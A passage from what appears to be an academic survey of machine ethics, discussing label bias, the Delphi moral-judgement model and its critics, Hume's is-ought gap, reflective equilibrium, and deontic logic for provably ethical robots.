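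Removing the offending inputs may not remove the bias. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that its engineers had trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The engineers made it neutral to that word and some others, but they could not rule out that other details would act as stand-ins for sex.

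The result also depends on who supplies the behaviour. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that adapted to its conversations on Twitter. Some users set out to teach it abuse, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day of its launch, after it had posted racist messages. Unlike the selectors at St George's, these users were trying to corrupt the program. They knew that it would copy them, so their messages were not a fair sample even of how they normally talked.

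### Asking about facts and asking about violations

A copy can go wrong even when people judge well and without bias, if the designer copies their answers to the wrong question. Suppose a website forbids threats. A seemingly sensible way to automate this rule is to ask people which comments contain threats, train a model on their answers, and have it flag every comment in which it detects a threat. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same verdicts as asking people directly which comments break the rule.

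They wrote four codes, each of which forbids three features, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each code:

- a dress code against high skin exposure, text or pictures on clothes, and short shorts or skirts;
- a school meal policy against high sugar, a lot of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables;
- a pet code for a block of flats, against dogs that are large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance;
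- forum guidelines against negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language.

Twenty people who did not see the rule answered only factual questions about each item, such as whether the dog was large. Balagopalan and colleagues then applied the rule to their answers, counting a violation whenever someone said that at least one forbidden feature was present. Another 20 people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Because the rule depends only on the features, the two procedures should give the same result.

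The factual answers produced more violations than the other group's answers under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. When each item was tested separately, the difference between the two groups was statistically significant for 37.8 per cent of the meals but only 3.5 per cent of the comments. The gap was usually wider for disputable items. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual answers disagreed with the majority, 63 per cent showed a significant difference.

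Errors that add up across features might explain part of the gap, but they cannot easily explain all of it. If people wrongly report an absent feature 5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, then asking about three absent features yields at least one false report, and so a false violation, 14 per cent of the time. But for 11 of the 12 features taken singly, people judging violations were less likely to say that the feature was there. And when Balagopalan and colleagues had people who knew the rule go through the features before giving a verdict, their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of people who gave a verdict first.

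Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether people who see the rule judge differently because they know more about the setting, since skin exposure that is high for an office may be normal for a party. They asked a further group the factual questions with context added, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap between factual answers and verdicts remained. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it broke it, also made no significant difference.

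Balagopalan and colleagues' suggested explanation is that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt, because a mistaken verdict could make the owner lose their home, while a mistake about a dog's size is only a wrong description. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that a dog counts as large. If wrongly answering "large" is as bad as wrongly answering "not large", she should answer "large" whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure, so she does. If she thinks a wrongful accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, she should accuse only when she is more than two-thirds sure, so she lets the dog stay, even though her belief about its size is the same. This hypothesis fits the results well, but the experiments did not test it directly.

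The difference between the two sets of labels carries over to models trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues trained standard image and text classifiers on each set and compared their output with people's direct verdicts on new items. The classifiers trained on factual answers were less accurate and more often flagged items that people had let pass. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. On the forum comments, using a larger model raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, while training a smaller model on direct verdicts raised it by 5.5. That comparison is less secure than the others because the results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

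The harsher judgements are not necessarily wrong, since someone who reads rules literally might prefer the factual answers and regard the other group as lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first and then apply the rule, or to reach a verdict and then justify it. They point out that juries usually give only a verdict and that many officials give reasons only if someone appeals. Their results show only that a system built on factual answers will not reproduce the verdicts people would have given, which matters if a platform promises its users the judgement of an ordinary moderator.

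Balagopalan and colleagues mainly recommend that developers collect human verdicts to train any system that will give verdicts. Labellers should see the actual rule and work in conditions that discourage prejudice. Collecting verdicts this way costs more than reusing old labels, but a developer with only factual labels can train the model further on a smaller set of verdicts. At a minimum, users should test the system on verdicts from the setting where it will operate. Balagopalan and colleagues also want developers to publish the questions they asked labellers, and think regulation may be necessary because ready-made labels are so cheap.

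The gap may be larger or smaller in other settings. The codes were fictional, the participants came from one online labour market, and the researchers chose items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present. Balagopalan and colleagues call for tests with experts and other groups, and for experiments that vary how subjective the features are.

### Two ways to instruct annotators

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that developers should decide in advance whether they want the personal opinions of annotators, the people who label training data. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with ordinary language.) In descriptive annotation, annotators say what they personally think, which is what a researcher studying attitudes to hate speech needs. In prescriptive annotation,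 they set their opinions aside and apply written guidelines, as a company enforcing its content policy would need them to do. According to the paper, most existing datasets fall between the two and serve neither purpose.

Sixty annotators, divided at random into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?", and pairs of annotators in it agreed on 74 per cent of posts on average. The second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines, and pairs agreed on 94 per cent. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition, and pairs agreed on 73 per cent.

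Raw agreement can mislead, since annotators who call nearly everything harmless will often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.20 when annotators gave their personal opinion, 0.78 when they used the full guidelines and 0.15 when they used the short definition. Telling annotators to apply a standard evidently did little to improve agreement unless the guidelines spelled the standard out.

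Prescriptive annotation, as Röttger and colleagues define it, produces labels that follow a given policy, whether the policy is good or bad. Their terms therefore match the usual ones in ethics only loosely, although they say that the terms match. St George's could have written its selectors' preferences into guidelines and had trained annotators apply them consistently. The resulting dataset would be prescriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense, but it would not show whom a medical school ought to admit. Writing the preferences down would at least have let people challenge them, which Röttger and colleagues count among the benefits of guidelines.

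Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger and colleagues' methods as descriptive. They argue that even the annotators with guidelines were assessing facts about a post, not whether it broke a rule. This seems debatable, because deciding whether a post meets a policy's criteria for hate speech is close to deciding whether it violates the policy. The labels that Balagopalan and colleagues call normative are also descriptive in the ordinary sense, since they only record the verdicts that certain people gave.

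High agreement among annotators has the same limits as high agreement between a program and a panel. Detailed guidelines reduce random inconsistency, but they do not remove a bias that is in the guidelines themselves or that all the annotators share. Röttger and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap and others in which annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. More targeted instructions reduced the racial bias but did not eliminate it. If most annotators share a bias, a majority vote makes the biased answer the official label and discards the dissenting answers that might have revealed the bias.

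## Can facts about what people judge establish what a machine should do?

A majority vote among annotators shows what most of them think. A developer who turns the result into an instruction for a machine also needs a reason why the machine should do what most annotators approve of. Collecting more votes cannot provide that reason, because it only adds facts about what annotators think.

David Hume drew attention to this kind of step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that moral writers would describe God or human affairs using "is" and then, without comment, begin to use "ought". He wanted them to explain how an "ought" statement could follow from "is" statements. Scholars disagree about how much he meant by the remark, but philosophers usually trace the is-ought gap to it.

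### Hume's gap and Moore's fallacy

AI researchers often call the is-ought gap the "naturalistic fallacy". The philosopher G. E. Moore introduced that term in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for a different mistake, defining goodness as some other property, such as pleasantness. People can sensibly ask, "This is pleasant, but is it good?" If "good" meant "pleasant", the question would be as empty as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. Moore thought every such definition would fail this test, including non-natural ones such as "good means commanded by God".

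Hume's gap concerns inferences, while Moore's fallacy concerns definitions, and a developer can make either mistake without the other. If she concludes that a car should roll through stop signs because most drivers do, she has made a bad inference without defining anything. If she defines "wrong" as "disapproved of by most drivers", she can validly infer a verdict from a survey, but Moore's question challenges her definition. In the crossroads example, 85 of 100 drivers called rolling through wrong, and someone who understands that figure can still ask whether rolling through is wrong.

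Many philosophers answer Moore with the example of water, which is H₂O even though people could once sensibly ask whether it was. Similarly, "wrong" and "disapproved of" might differ in meaning but refer to the same property. That would answer Moore but leave Hume's gap open, because anyone who used this identity in an argument would still have to state it as a premise and defend it.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, use Moore's term for what is essentially the is-ought gap, but they state the gap precisely. For any argument with a conclusion c and a full set of premises p, their rule is

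N(c) ∧ G(c) → N(p).

If a conclusion is prescriptive and the premises alone ground it, at least one premise must be prescriptive. So if every premise is factual, the conclusion is either factual too or has a prescriptive part that the premises don't support.

Their test case is the argument "Few people tell the truth. Therefore, not telling the truth is ethical." The premise is about how many people tell the truth, while the conclusion is about whether lying is ethical, so the argument breaks the rule. Lying could still be ethical, but the number of people who do it doesn't establish that. Adding the premise "Whatever most people do is ethical" would make the argument valid, but it would also imply that littering is ethical in any town where most people litter. The premise "Many people find deception to be unethical" doesn't establish that deception is unethical either, because it is only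 a fact about people's opinions.

The word "ground" in the rule deals with a logical trick. From "Few people tell the truth" it follows that either not everyone tells the truth or lying is ethical, because an either-or statement is true whenever one half of it is. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior used statements like this to argue that prescriptive conclusions can follow from factual premises. If the either-or statement counts as prescriptive, it already follows from a purely factual premise. If it counts as factual, then adding the factual claim "Everyone tells the truth" leads to "Lying is ethical". Kim and colleagues reply that nothing in the premise grounds the prescriptive half. This seems right for practical purposes. Nobody could use the trick to justify lying, because the second step requires everyone to tell the truth and the first relies on the fact that few people do.

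### "Machines ought to have our values"

A developer can avoid the fallacy by explicitly adding a bridge premise, a prescriptive premise that lets a fact about people support a conclusion about what ought to be done. An obvious candidate is "Machines ought to have our values". Together with the fact that people value honesty, this premise validly implies that machines ought to value honesty.

Kim and colleagues accept that this argument is valid but make two objections to its bridge premise. The first is that most people cheat a little, and machines that imitated them would cause harm. The second is that the premise is self-defeating, because people expect to see both good and bad behaviour in others and do not want to have all the values they observe.

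A defender can answer the first objection by distinguishing values from behaviour. Someone who pads her expenses may sincerely think that cheating is wrong, and if so, a machine with her values would not pad expenses. But the developer then has to separate her values from her lapses, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that this cannot be done from behaviour alone. Asking her is better, though her answers will also contain errors. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people rationalized what they had done, judged an act more harshly when they disliked its outcome, and forgot moral rules after cheating.

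The second objection, that the premise defeats itself, holds only if "our values" includes everything that anyone has been seen to value. If people reject some of the values they see in others, that rejection is also one of their values, and a machine could copy it. A defender can instead say that machines ought to have the values that people would endorse for machines. This version is more plausible, but more observation cannot settle whose endorsement counts and under what conditions.

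Because of the two objections, Kim and colleagues distinguish two approaches to value alignment. Imitative alignment, which they call "mimetic", copies human activity such as choices, survey answers or expressions of value. Anchored alignment ties a machine's behaviour to principles or values that do not depend on what people do. For example, an imitative machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest except where moral philosophers widely accept lying, such as to an armed madman who asks where your spouse is.

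A hybrid design combines the two, and one of Kim and colleagues' examples shows how little anchoring they require of one. Johnson and Kuipers built a robot wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method might produce a "demon wheelchair" that jostled people on a crowded New York street. They call the design hybrid because the researchers had chosen a setting in which people behaved well. On this account, the ethical standard came entirely from the researchers' choice of whom to watch, and no principle was built into the machine. This blurs the boundary with imitative alignment, since the developers of any imitative system choose whom to copy. A developer who claims only to be describing people may therefore already have made a prescriptive decision.

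### How Delphi was built and scored

The fullest argument over this problem concerns Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In *Delphi*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it to give moral verdicts on short descriptions of actions. It classed each action as good, bad or discretionary (a matter of personal choice) and added a phrase such as "it's rude". Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save your child is okay, and killing a bear to please your child is wrong.

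The training data, which Jiang and colleagues named the Commonsense Norm Bank, contained 1.7 million examples from five existing datasets. Most came from a collection of rules of thumb written by paid online workers about everyday situations, for example that it is rude to run a blender at 5am. Some of these situations came from Reddit forums and an advice column. The data contained fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgements, because the researchers also turned statements into questions, added context to actions and generated negated versions of the rules automatically.

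Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 descriptions that it had not been trained on. A verdict passed if at least two of three crowdworkers judged it plausible. Delphi scored 92.1 per cent, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 83.9 per cent with 30 worked examples and extensively adjusted instructions. On 2,160 questions designed to be tricky, Delphi scored 80.6 per cent and GPT-3 scored 75.8 per cent.

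All of these figures measure agreement with people, which suits Jiang and colleagues' stated aim of investigating descriptive ethics rather than modelling moral "truths". But they also wrote that machine ethics needs a repository of knowledge about "what is right and wrong", and the last of their four stages for a machine ethics system was to judge what action to take. Agreement with people can support the descriptive claim, but it does not show that the system's verdicts are right.

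### The charge that Delphi prescribes

The researchers opened Delphi to the public in October 2021, and users soon posted examples of its flaws. The team changed the website to stress that Delphi was a research demonstration and updated the software to block racist and sexist verdicts.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, rejected the claim that Delphi was "the first unified model of descriptive ethics". They argue that a moral judgement prescribes how an action or the world ought to be, so a system that produces moral judgements for any situation a user types in creates and reinforces norms, whatever its builders intend. To describe moral opinion, a psychologist would survey several populations and report how they differ, whereas Delphi gives a single answer.

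The charge is right about Delphi's output but does not apply to all predictions of moral judgements. A pollster who forecasts that 85 per cent of drivers will call an act wrong is not judging the act herself. Delphi printed "It's rude", with no indication of whose view this was. Printing "Most American crowdworkers would probably call this rude" would have made the output a forecast like the pollster's. But better labelling would not help once another program used the prediction to choose an action, because that program would be using the crowd's view as a standard.

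Talat and colleagues also point out that description and prescription have conflicting requirements for the data. Jiang and colleagues presented the diversity of the judgements in their data as a strength. It is a strength in a description, since people do disagree. But a set of instructions that included every conflicting judgement would contradict itself, so a builder who wants instructions must discard some judgements or merge them.

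Delphi's builders relied on averages and majorities, which Talat and colleagues say can work for some questions but not others. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average guess in a contest to judge an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because moral questions have no single answer that anyone can measure. Some philosophers would dispute that claim, but the argument holds even if every moral question has one right answer, because averaging keeps any bias that most people share, as it did with the driving examiners. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe.

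Their last complaint concerns responsibility. A crowdworker can answer for her own judgement, and others can argue with her. Once a model is trained on her judgement, she has no control over the verdicts it helps to produce and usually doesn't know about them. The model cannot answer for them either, and its builders can say that it only reflects common opinion. Talat and colleagues think that moral views improve through dissent, as they did over slavery, and that a system which turns existing opinion into verdicts leaves people nobody to argue with. They suggest making machines safe the way seat belts make cars safe, without having the machines attempt moral reasoning.

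### What a 70 to 30 split tells a machine

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, examined whose opinions Delphi reflected by giving it adapted versions of standard psychological questionnaires about morality. Delphi's answers ranked personal autonomy above community and religion, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. These rankings resemble the views of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, who probably supplied most of the labels. The evidence is indirect because nobody had recorded the annotators' politics.

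Delphi's answers were not always consistent. It disagreed with the statement that an action can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions, and also with the statement that such an action may be wrong. It also classed 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People are inconsistent too, but Fraser and colleagues argue that a program used by many people is more like a policy than a person, and that people rightly expect more consistency from a policy.

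A single verdict on a divisive question does not show how much people disagree. According to media reports, an early version of Delphi answered "It's murder" to the prompt "Aborting a baby", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". Neither answer reflects the division of opinion among Americans. In a 2021 Pew Research survey, 59 per cent said that abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39 per cent said that it should be illegal.

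An obvious improvement is to predict the whole distribution of answers, as in the value problem of Kierans and colleagues. Fraser and colleagues welcome this as better description but ask what a machine should do with the result. Suppose it learns that 70 per cent of annotators think an action right and 30 per cent think it wrong. It could always act, following the majority, or act 70 per cent of the time to match the split. It could also refrain whenever a substantial minority objects, or ask the person it is working for. The figures are compatible with all these rules, and choosing between them is a prescriptive decision.

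A decision theorist might treat the 30 per cent as a probability of 0.3 that the action is wrong, and weigh the two possible mistakes as in the example of the dog that might be too large. If a wrong action is three times as bad as needlessly holding back, the machine should hold back (0.3 × 3 = 0.9, against 0.7), even though most people approve. If it is only twice as bad, the machine should go ahead. But we can't learn from the survey how much worse one mistake is than the other, or whether the share of people who object equals the chance that they are right. For example, if the action is filming people in a changing room and the 30 per cent are the people being filmed, their objection may be enough to make it wrong.

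### The developers' later position

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, published four years after the first paper, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) described Delphi more cautiously, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of American participants, who were mainly white and educated. They published the Norm Bank without necessarily endorsing its judgements and wrote that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. They left it to theorists and society at large to debate whether a better successor should ever give people direct ethical advice.

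They reported a new score of 92.8 per cent, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Crowdworkers again judged the verdicts.

Jiang and colleagues gave two reasons for training machines on examples of human judgement instead of starting from principles. The first is that machines have trouble applying abstract rules when the rules conflict, as when a lie would spare someone's feelings. The second is that researchers who start from principles must choose them, while using a large collection of other people's judgements reduces the influence of the researchers' own values. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that some value-laden choices were unavoidable. Those choices included whose judgements to use and how to settle disagreements, so the second reason supports asking more people, but the result is still not neutral.

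Their test for bias needed a standard from outside the data. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted any disagreement from Delphi as an error. Delphi erred in 1.3 per cent of cases, and in 6.07 per cent of those about social class or wealth. When the statements said that people "should have" a right, the overall error rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original errors may therefore come from ambiguity, since "poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a claim about how they are currently treated.

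Two modified versions addressed these faults. For Delphi+, the team selected 78,131 questions from the public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had crowdworkers correct the answers. The error rates fell to 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. The other version combined Delphi's predictions with ten written moral principles, such as "do not kill", and chose the verdict that left the fewest contradictions. It was 3.7 per cent more accurate on morally charged trick questions but 2.0 per cent less accurate on the Norm Bank. If agreement with the crowd were the only standard, this loss of accuracy would simply be a fault.

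The two sides had moved closer on the central point. Jiang and colleagues now acknowledged that a model built only on crowd judgements inherits the crowd's shared prejudices. They called this a crucial limitation and wanted principles to correct it. This answers part of the criticism by Talat and colleagues, who objected to training on crowd judgements "with no ethical framework". It does not answer the complaint about responsibility, because a user who disputes a verdict still has nobody to argue with.

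### Considered judgements and reflective equilibrium

The critics' arguments do not show that ethics can do without human judgement. Kim and colleagues treat honesty, fairness and health as valuable in themselves, and anchored alignment takes its standards from these values. If someone doubts that fairness matters, it is hard to persuade them without appealing to cases where they already think unfair treatment is wrong.

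Jiang and colleagues trace their method to a 1951 paper by the philosopher John Rawls, *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. Rawls proposed collecting moral judgements about particular cases and looking for principles that would explain them. The judgements had to be careful, confident and free of personal advantage, and the judges had to be reasonably intelligent and well informed, open to argument, and able to sympathize with the interests at stake. Jiang and colleagues call their system, Delphi, a large-scale implementation of his idea, but paid workers labelling short snippets of text do not closely match the judges he described.

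Rawls later developed the approach into what he called reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person adjusts her principles and her judgements to each other until they fit together, and she may revise any of them. Suppose she believes that lying is always wrong but also judges that she should lie to the madman at the door. She may revise the principle so that it allows lies that prevent serious harm. Under the new principle, the small lies she tells to get out of dinner invitations are still wrong, though she had thought them harmless. She can add another exception or decide that she was wrong about those lies.

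Rawls's method starts from prescriptive premises, so it does not derive an "ought" from an "is". A person using it reasons from a claim about what to do, such as "I should lie to the madman". An observer who records that she believes this has only a fact about her. Delphi's training data consist of such records, so a developer who wants to use them in Rawls's method must first adopt some of the recorded judgements as her own.

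Reflective equilibrium also assumes that considered judgements deserve some initial trust. W. D. Ross, whom Kim and colleagues quote, held that ethics takes its data from what "thoughtful and well-educated people" believe about morality, much as a natural science takes its data from observation. Kim and colleagues reply that irrelevant details of a situation can sway moral intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from other people's. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which intuitions were surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Both findings may be correct, since an irrelevant detail could mislead every group in the same way. Stability across groups is therefore weak evidence that the intuitions are sound. A consistent bigot could also reach equilibrium, and a defender of the method needs a further standard to say what is wrong with his starting point.

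### Democratic legitimacy

Another defence of giving weight to public opinion is that people should have a say in the rules they must live with, whether or not the public is usually right. This is a more attractive bridge premise than "Machines ought to have our values". A car or chatbot imposes its designers' decisions on people who never chose the designers. Even if the engineers have better moral judgement than the average citizen, they may have no right to decide for everyone.

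Labelling data differs from voting in ways that weaken the case for prescribing from the labels. Voters know they are making a decision, can hear the arguments beforehand and can reverse the result later, whereas the people who labelled Delphi's data were doing paid piecework. Talat and colleagues call building a prescriptive model from such judgements "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority that never took part in a decision.

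Real votes can also produce unjust rules. Kim and colleagues give the example of the Pennsylvania constitutional convention of 1837–38, which voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. Supporters of democracy can object that Black men had no say in the decision. That is a strong objection, but it depends on a view about who ought to be included, which cannot be established by counting the votes cast. Most supporters of democracy also accept that no majority should be able to take away certain rights, and they have to say which ones.

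### Idealised preferences

Many objections to copying human preferences concern mistakes, so a natural response is to use the preferences people would have without those mistakes. The driver at the crossroads wants to roll through because she does not know that a cyclist is coming along the side road, hidden by the hedge. If she knew, she would want to stop. A car that stopped for her would override her current wish and do what she would want with better information.

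In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton developed a theory of this kind, in which what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that those wishes agreed. Kim and colleagues' objection about cheating does not apply to these proposals if well-informed people would not want machines to cheat.

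The main difficulty is deciding which changes count as improvements. If the idealisation corrects only factual errors and bad logic, it may leave cruelty untouched, since a torturer can understand exactly what he is doing to his victim. If it also makes people kind and fair, it will give better results, but only because the designer chose to add those values. A middle course is to change people's characters only in the ways they themselves want, which would make a man less jealous if he wished to be, but would leave a man who is content with his cruelty as cruel as before.

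Idealised preferences are also hard to learn from data, because a system would have to predict what people would want if they were fully informed. Nobody ever is, so no record of choices could confirm the prediction. The defence still requires the premise that a machine ought to serve idealised preferences, and a way to decide between people whose idealised preferences conflict.

### Views on which attitudes make things right

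The most direct challenge to the critics comes from metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. On some views, human attitudes are part of what makes an act right or wrong. This is easiest to see with rudeness. If people in some place take offence at eating with the left hand, then doing so is rude there, and no other fact about hands could show that they are mistaken. Delphi labelled the practice normal in India and Sri Lanka, an error that better data about people's reactions would have corrected.

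Some relativists say something similar about morality as a whole. They hold that an act is wrong, relative to a group, if it breaks standards the group accepts. Other philosophers give attitudes a smaller role. For example, someone may hold that a person's well-being depends on what she wants, but that the duty to care about it does not depend on what anyone wants.

If relativism is true, a developer can use surveys to learn what is wrong for a given group. The developer still needs relativism as a premise, and a survey cannot establish it, because people might all disapprove of an act without their disapproval being what makes it wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether relativism is a prescriptive claim or a factual claim about the nature of wrongness. If it is factual, it may be an exception to the is-ought gap. In either case, the developer has to argue for relativism separately and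 choose the group whose standards the machine will follow.

The simple version of relativism also has trouble explaining how reformers can be right. Someone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it would have been mistaken by that society's standards, but most people now think she was right. A relativist can reply that her neighbours would have agreed with her if they had fully understood what slaves suffered. Wrongness then depends on the attitudes people would have if they fully understood the facts, and the relativist has to explain what would have changed the mind of a slave owner who understood that suffering and did not care.

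## How does a machine derive an action from moral principles?

A developer who does not want a machine's standards to depend on people's attitudes can write down moral principles and have the machine work out what the principles require. One tool for this is deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

### Deontic logic

Ordinary logic uses letters for statements and symbols for "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Deontic logic adds an operator, O, for obligation. If s stands for "the car stops at the line", O(s) means that the car ought to stop at the line. Prohibition and permission can then be defined in terms of obligation:

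F(s) = O(¬s)

P(s) = ¬O(¬s)

Stopping is forbidden if not stopping is obligatory, and permissible if it is not forbidden. Conversely, stopping is obligatory if not stopping is impermissible, so O(s) is the same as ¬P(¬s).

One way to understand the operators is to imagine every way the night might go and keep only the versions in which everyone does everything they should. An obligatory act happens in all of these ideal versions, a permissible act in at least one, and a forbidden act in none.

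The standard system has two principles about obligation:

O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q))

O(p) → ¬O(¬p)

Under the transfer principle (upper line), q is obligatory if p is obligatory and it is obligatory that p implies q. Under the consistency principle (lower line), nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Suppose a car's code has two rules. The car ought to stop at the line, and it ought to be that, if it stops, it brakes gently (b). The machine can derive a permission as follows:

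1. O(s), a rule of the code.
2. O(s → b), a rule of the code.
3. O(s) → O(b), from line 2 by the transfer principle.
4. O(b), from lines 1 and 3.
5. ¬O(¬b), from line 4 by the consistency principle.
6. P(b), from line 5 by the definition of permission.

So the car may brake gently. The code does not mention the horn, so the machine cannot prove either that sounding it is permissible or that it is forbidden. Failing to prove that an act is forbidden does not prove that it is permissible.

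### Robots that act only on proofs

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes that a robot should perform an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. People first choose a moral code and translate it into the logic. They add general truths about time and events, and facts about the robot's workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem prover then searches for a proof. If the robot cannot reach a verdict, it suspends its behaviour while human overseers decide.

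Bringsjord and colleagues do not favour any moral theory, so a hospital could use utilitarian rules for doses of painkillers and stricter rules for mercy killing. They want proofs because a proof covers every case that fits its premises, while tests show only that a robot behaved well in the cases tried. This advantage holds only if the premises are true and the robot's hardware and software work as described.

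Bringsjord and colleagues work through a case in an intensive care unit with two robots. One looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover, and could switch off the life support to provide organs for five people on waiting lists. The other looks after a patient in extreme pain, and could delay an expensive drug to save the hospital money. The standard system can express what ought to happen but not who ought to bring it about, so they use a logic by the philosopher John Horty in which one can state that a particular robot "ought to see to it" that something happens. They compare four codes.

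| Code | Life-support robot must | Pain-drug robot must | Guarantees the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | switch it off | (no rule) | No |
| Humane | (no rule) | give the drug on time | No |
| Extended harsh | switch it off | delay the drug | No |
| Extended humane | keep it on | give the drug on time | Yes |

The best outcome is that both patients get their treatment. Delaying the drug is bad, switching off life support is worse, and doing both is worst. If the robots always fulfil the obligations in the code, as Bringsjord and colleagues assume, the best outcome follows only from the extended humane code. Without the extension, the humane code fails because it leaves the life-support robot free to kill its patient.

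This proof helps people choose a code, but it does not show that a particular act is permissible. People also ranked the outcomes before the proof began. If they had ranked the deadly, money-saving outcome highest, the same procedure would have picked the extended harsh code.

*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes a later system, an "adjudicator" program that decides when other machines disagree. In its example, a military squad is considering whether to destroy an old hospital building where terrorists may be preparing an attack, but civilians may also be inside. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle that permits an act with both good and bad effects only if the act is not forbidden in itself, its good effects sufficiently outweigh the bad, the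 agent intends only the good effects, and the bad effects are not the means to the good ones.

The only dispute is whether the good effects outweigh the bad. A high-altitude drone detects nobody in the building. A faulty low-altitude drone reports that someone is both inside and not inside, which the adjudicator treats as no opinion. Wall-penetrating radar then shows two people who seem to be assembling a weapon. After a repair, the low-altitude drone looks through a window and sees two civilians with a car engine. The adjudicator concludes that the good effects probably do not outweigh the bad, and does not approve the strike.

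The conflict between the machines in this example is about facts, not duties. The adjudicator's confidence in an answer depends on how many machines support it. Two oppose the strike, but for incompatible reasons, since one reports an empty building and the other reports two civilians. The high-altitude drone's report is wrong but still counts. Here the error favours caution, but in another case a similar error could favour an attack. Bringsjord and colleagues had implemented only part of the system.

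### Broken duties, missing rules and conflicts

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a puzzle about duties that arise only when someone has broken another duty. Bringsjord and colleagues give a hospital version, in which s means that a surgeon called Jones performs a life-saving operation and t means that he tells the patient he will perform it:

- Jones ought to operate: O(s).
- It ought to be that, if he operates, he tells the patient: O(s → t).
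- If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will: ¬s → O(¬t).
- He does not operate: ¬s.

All four statements could easily be true together. But O(t) follows from the top two, just as O(b) did for the car, and O(¬t) follows from the bottom two. Telling the patient is then both obligatory and forbidden, which contradicts the consistency principle.

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A robot that reasoned from these four statements could therefore prove that any act is permissible, including killing the patient. Even robots that never break their duties would have to work with people who break theirs, and Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge that their method must handle this.

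Rewriting the two "if" statements in the same form removes the contradiction, but then one of the four statements follows from another, even though each seems to add something. The usual repair is a conditional obligation, O(t | s), which means that t holds in the best situations where s holds. Jones tells the patient in the best situations where he operates, but not in the best situations where he doesn't. These duties are consistent because they concern different situations. Many versions also make duties depend on time. While Jones can still operate, he ought to do so and tell the patient, but once it is too late, he ought not to promise the operation.

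Rules may also omit something important. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car and the code has no rule about the horn, a car that must prove an action is permissible before taking it cannot sound the horn. It would have to ask a human, and there may be no time. The designer could instead make every action permissible unless the car can prove it is forbidden. That would allow the horn, but also any harmful act the code fails to prohibit. A sensible compromise is to require proof only for dangerous actions, though someone then has to list them.

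Missing facts cause similar problems. A common approach is to let the machine make default assumptions and withdraw them when it learns more. For example, it might assume there is no hidden side road until a map or sensor shows one. Bringsjord and colleagues imagine a critic complaining that their AI's knowledge appears "as if by magic", and they plan to connect their systems to databases of facts. More facts would help, but someone would still have to identify which ones are morally relevant.

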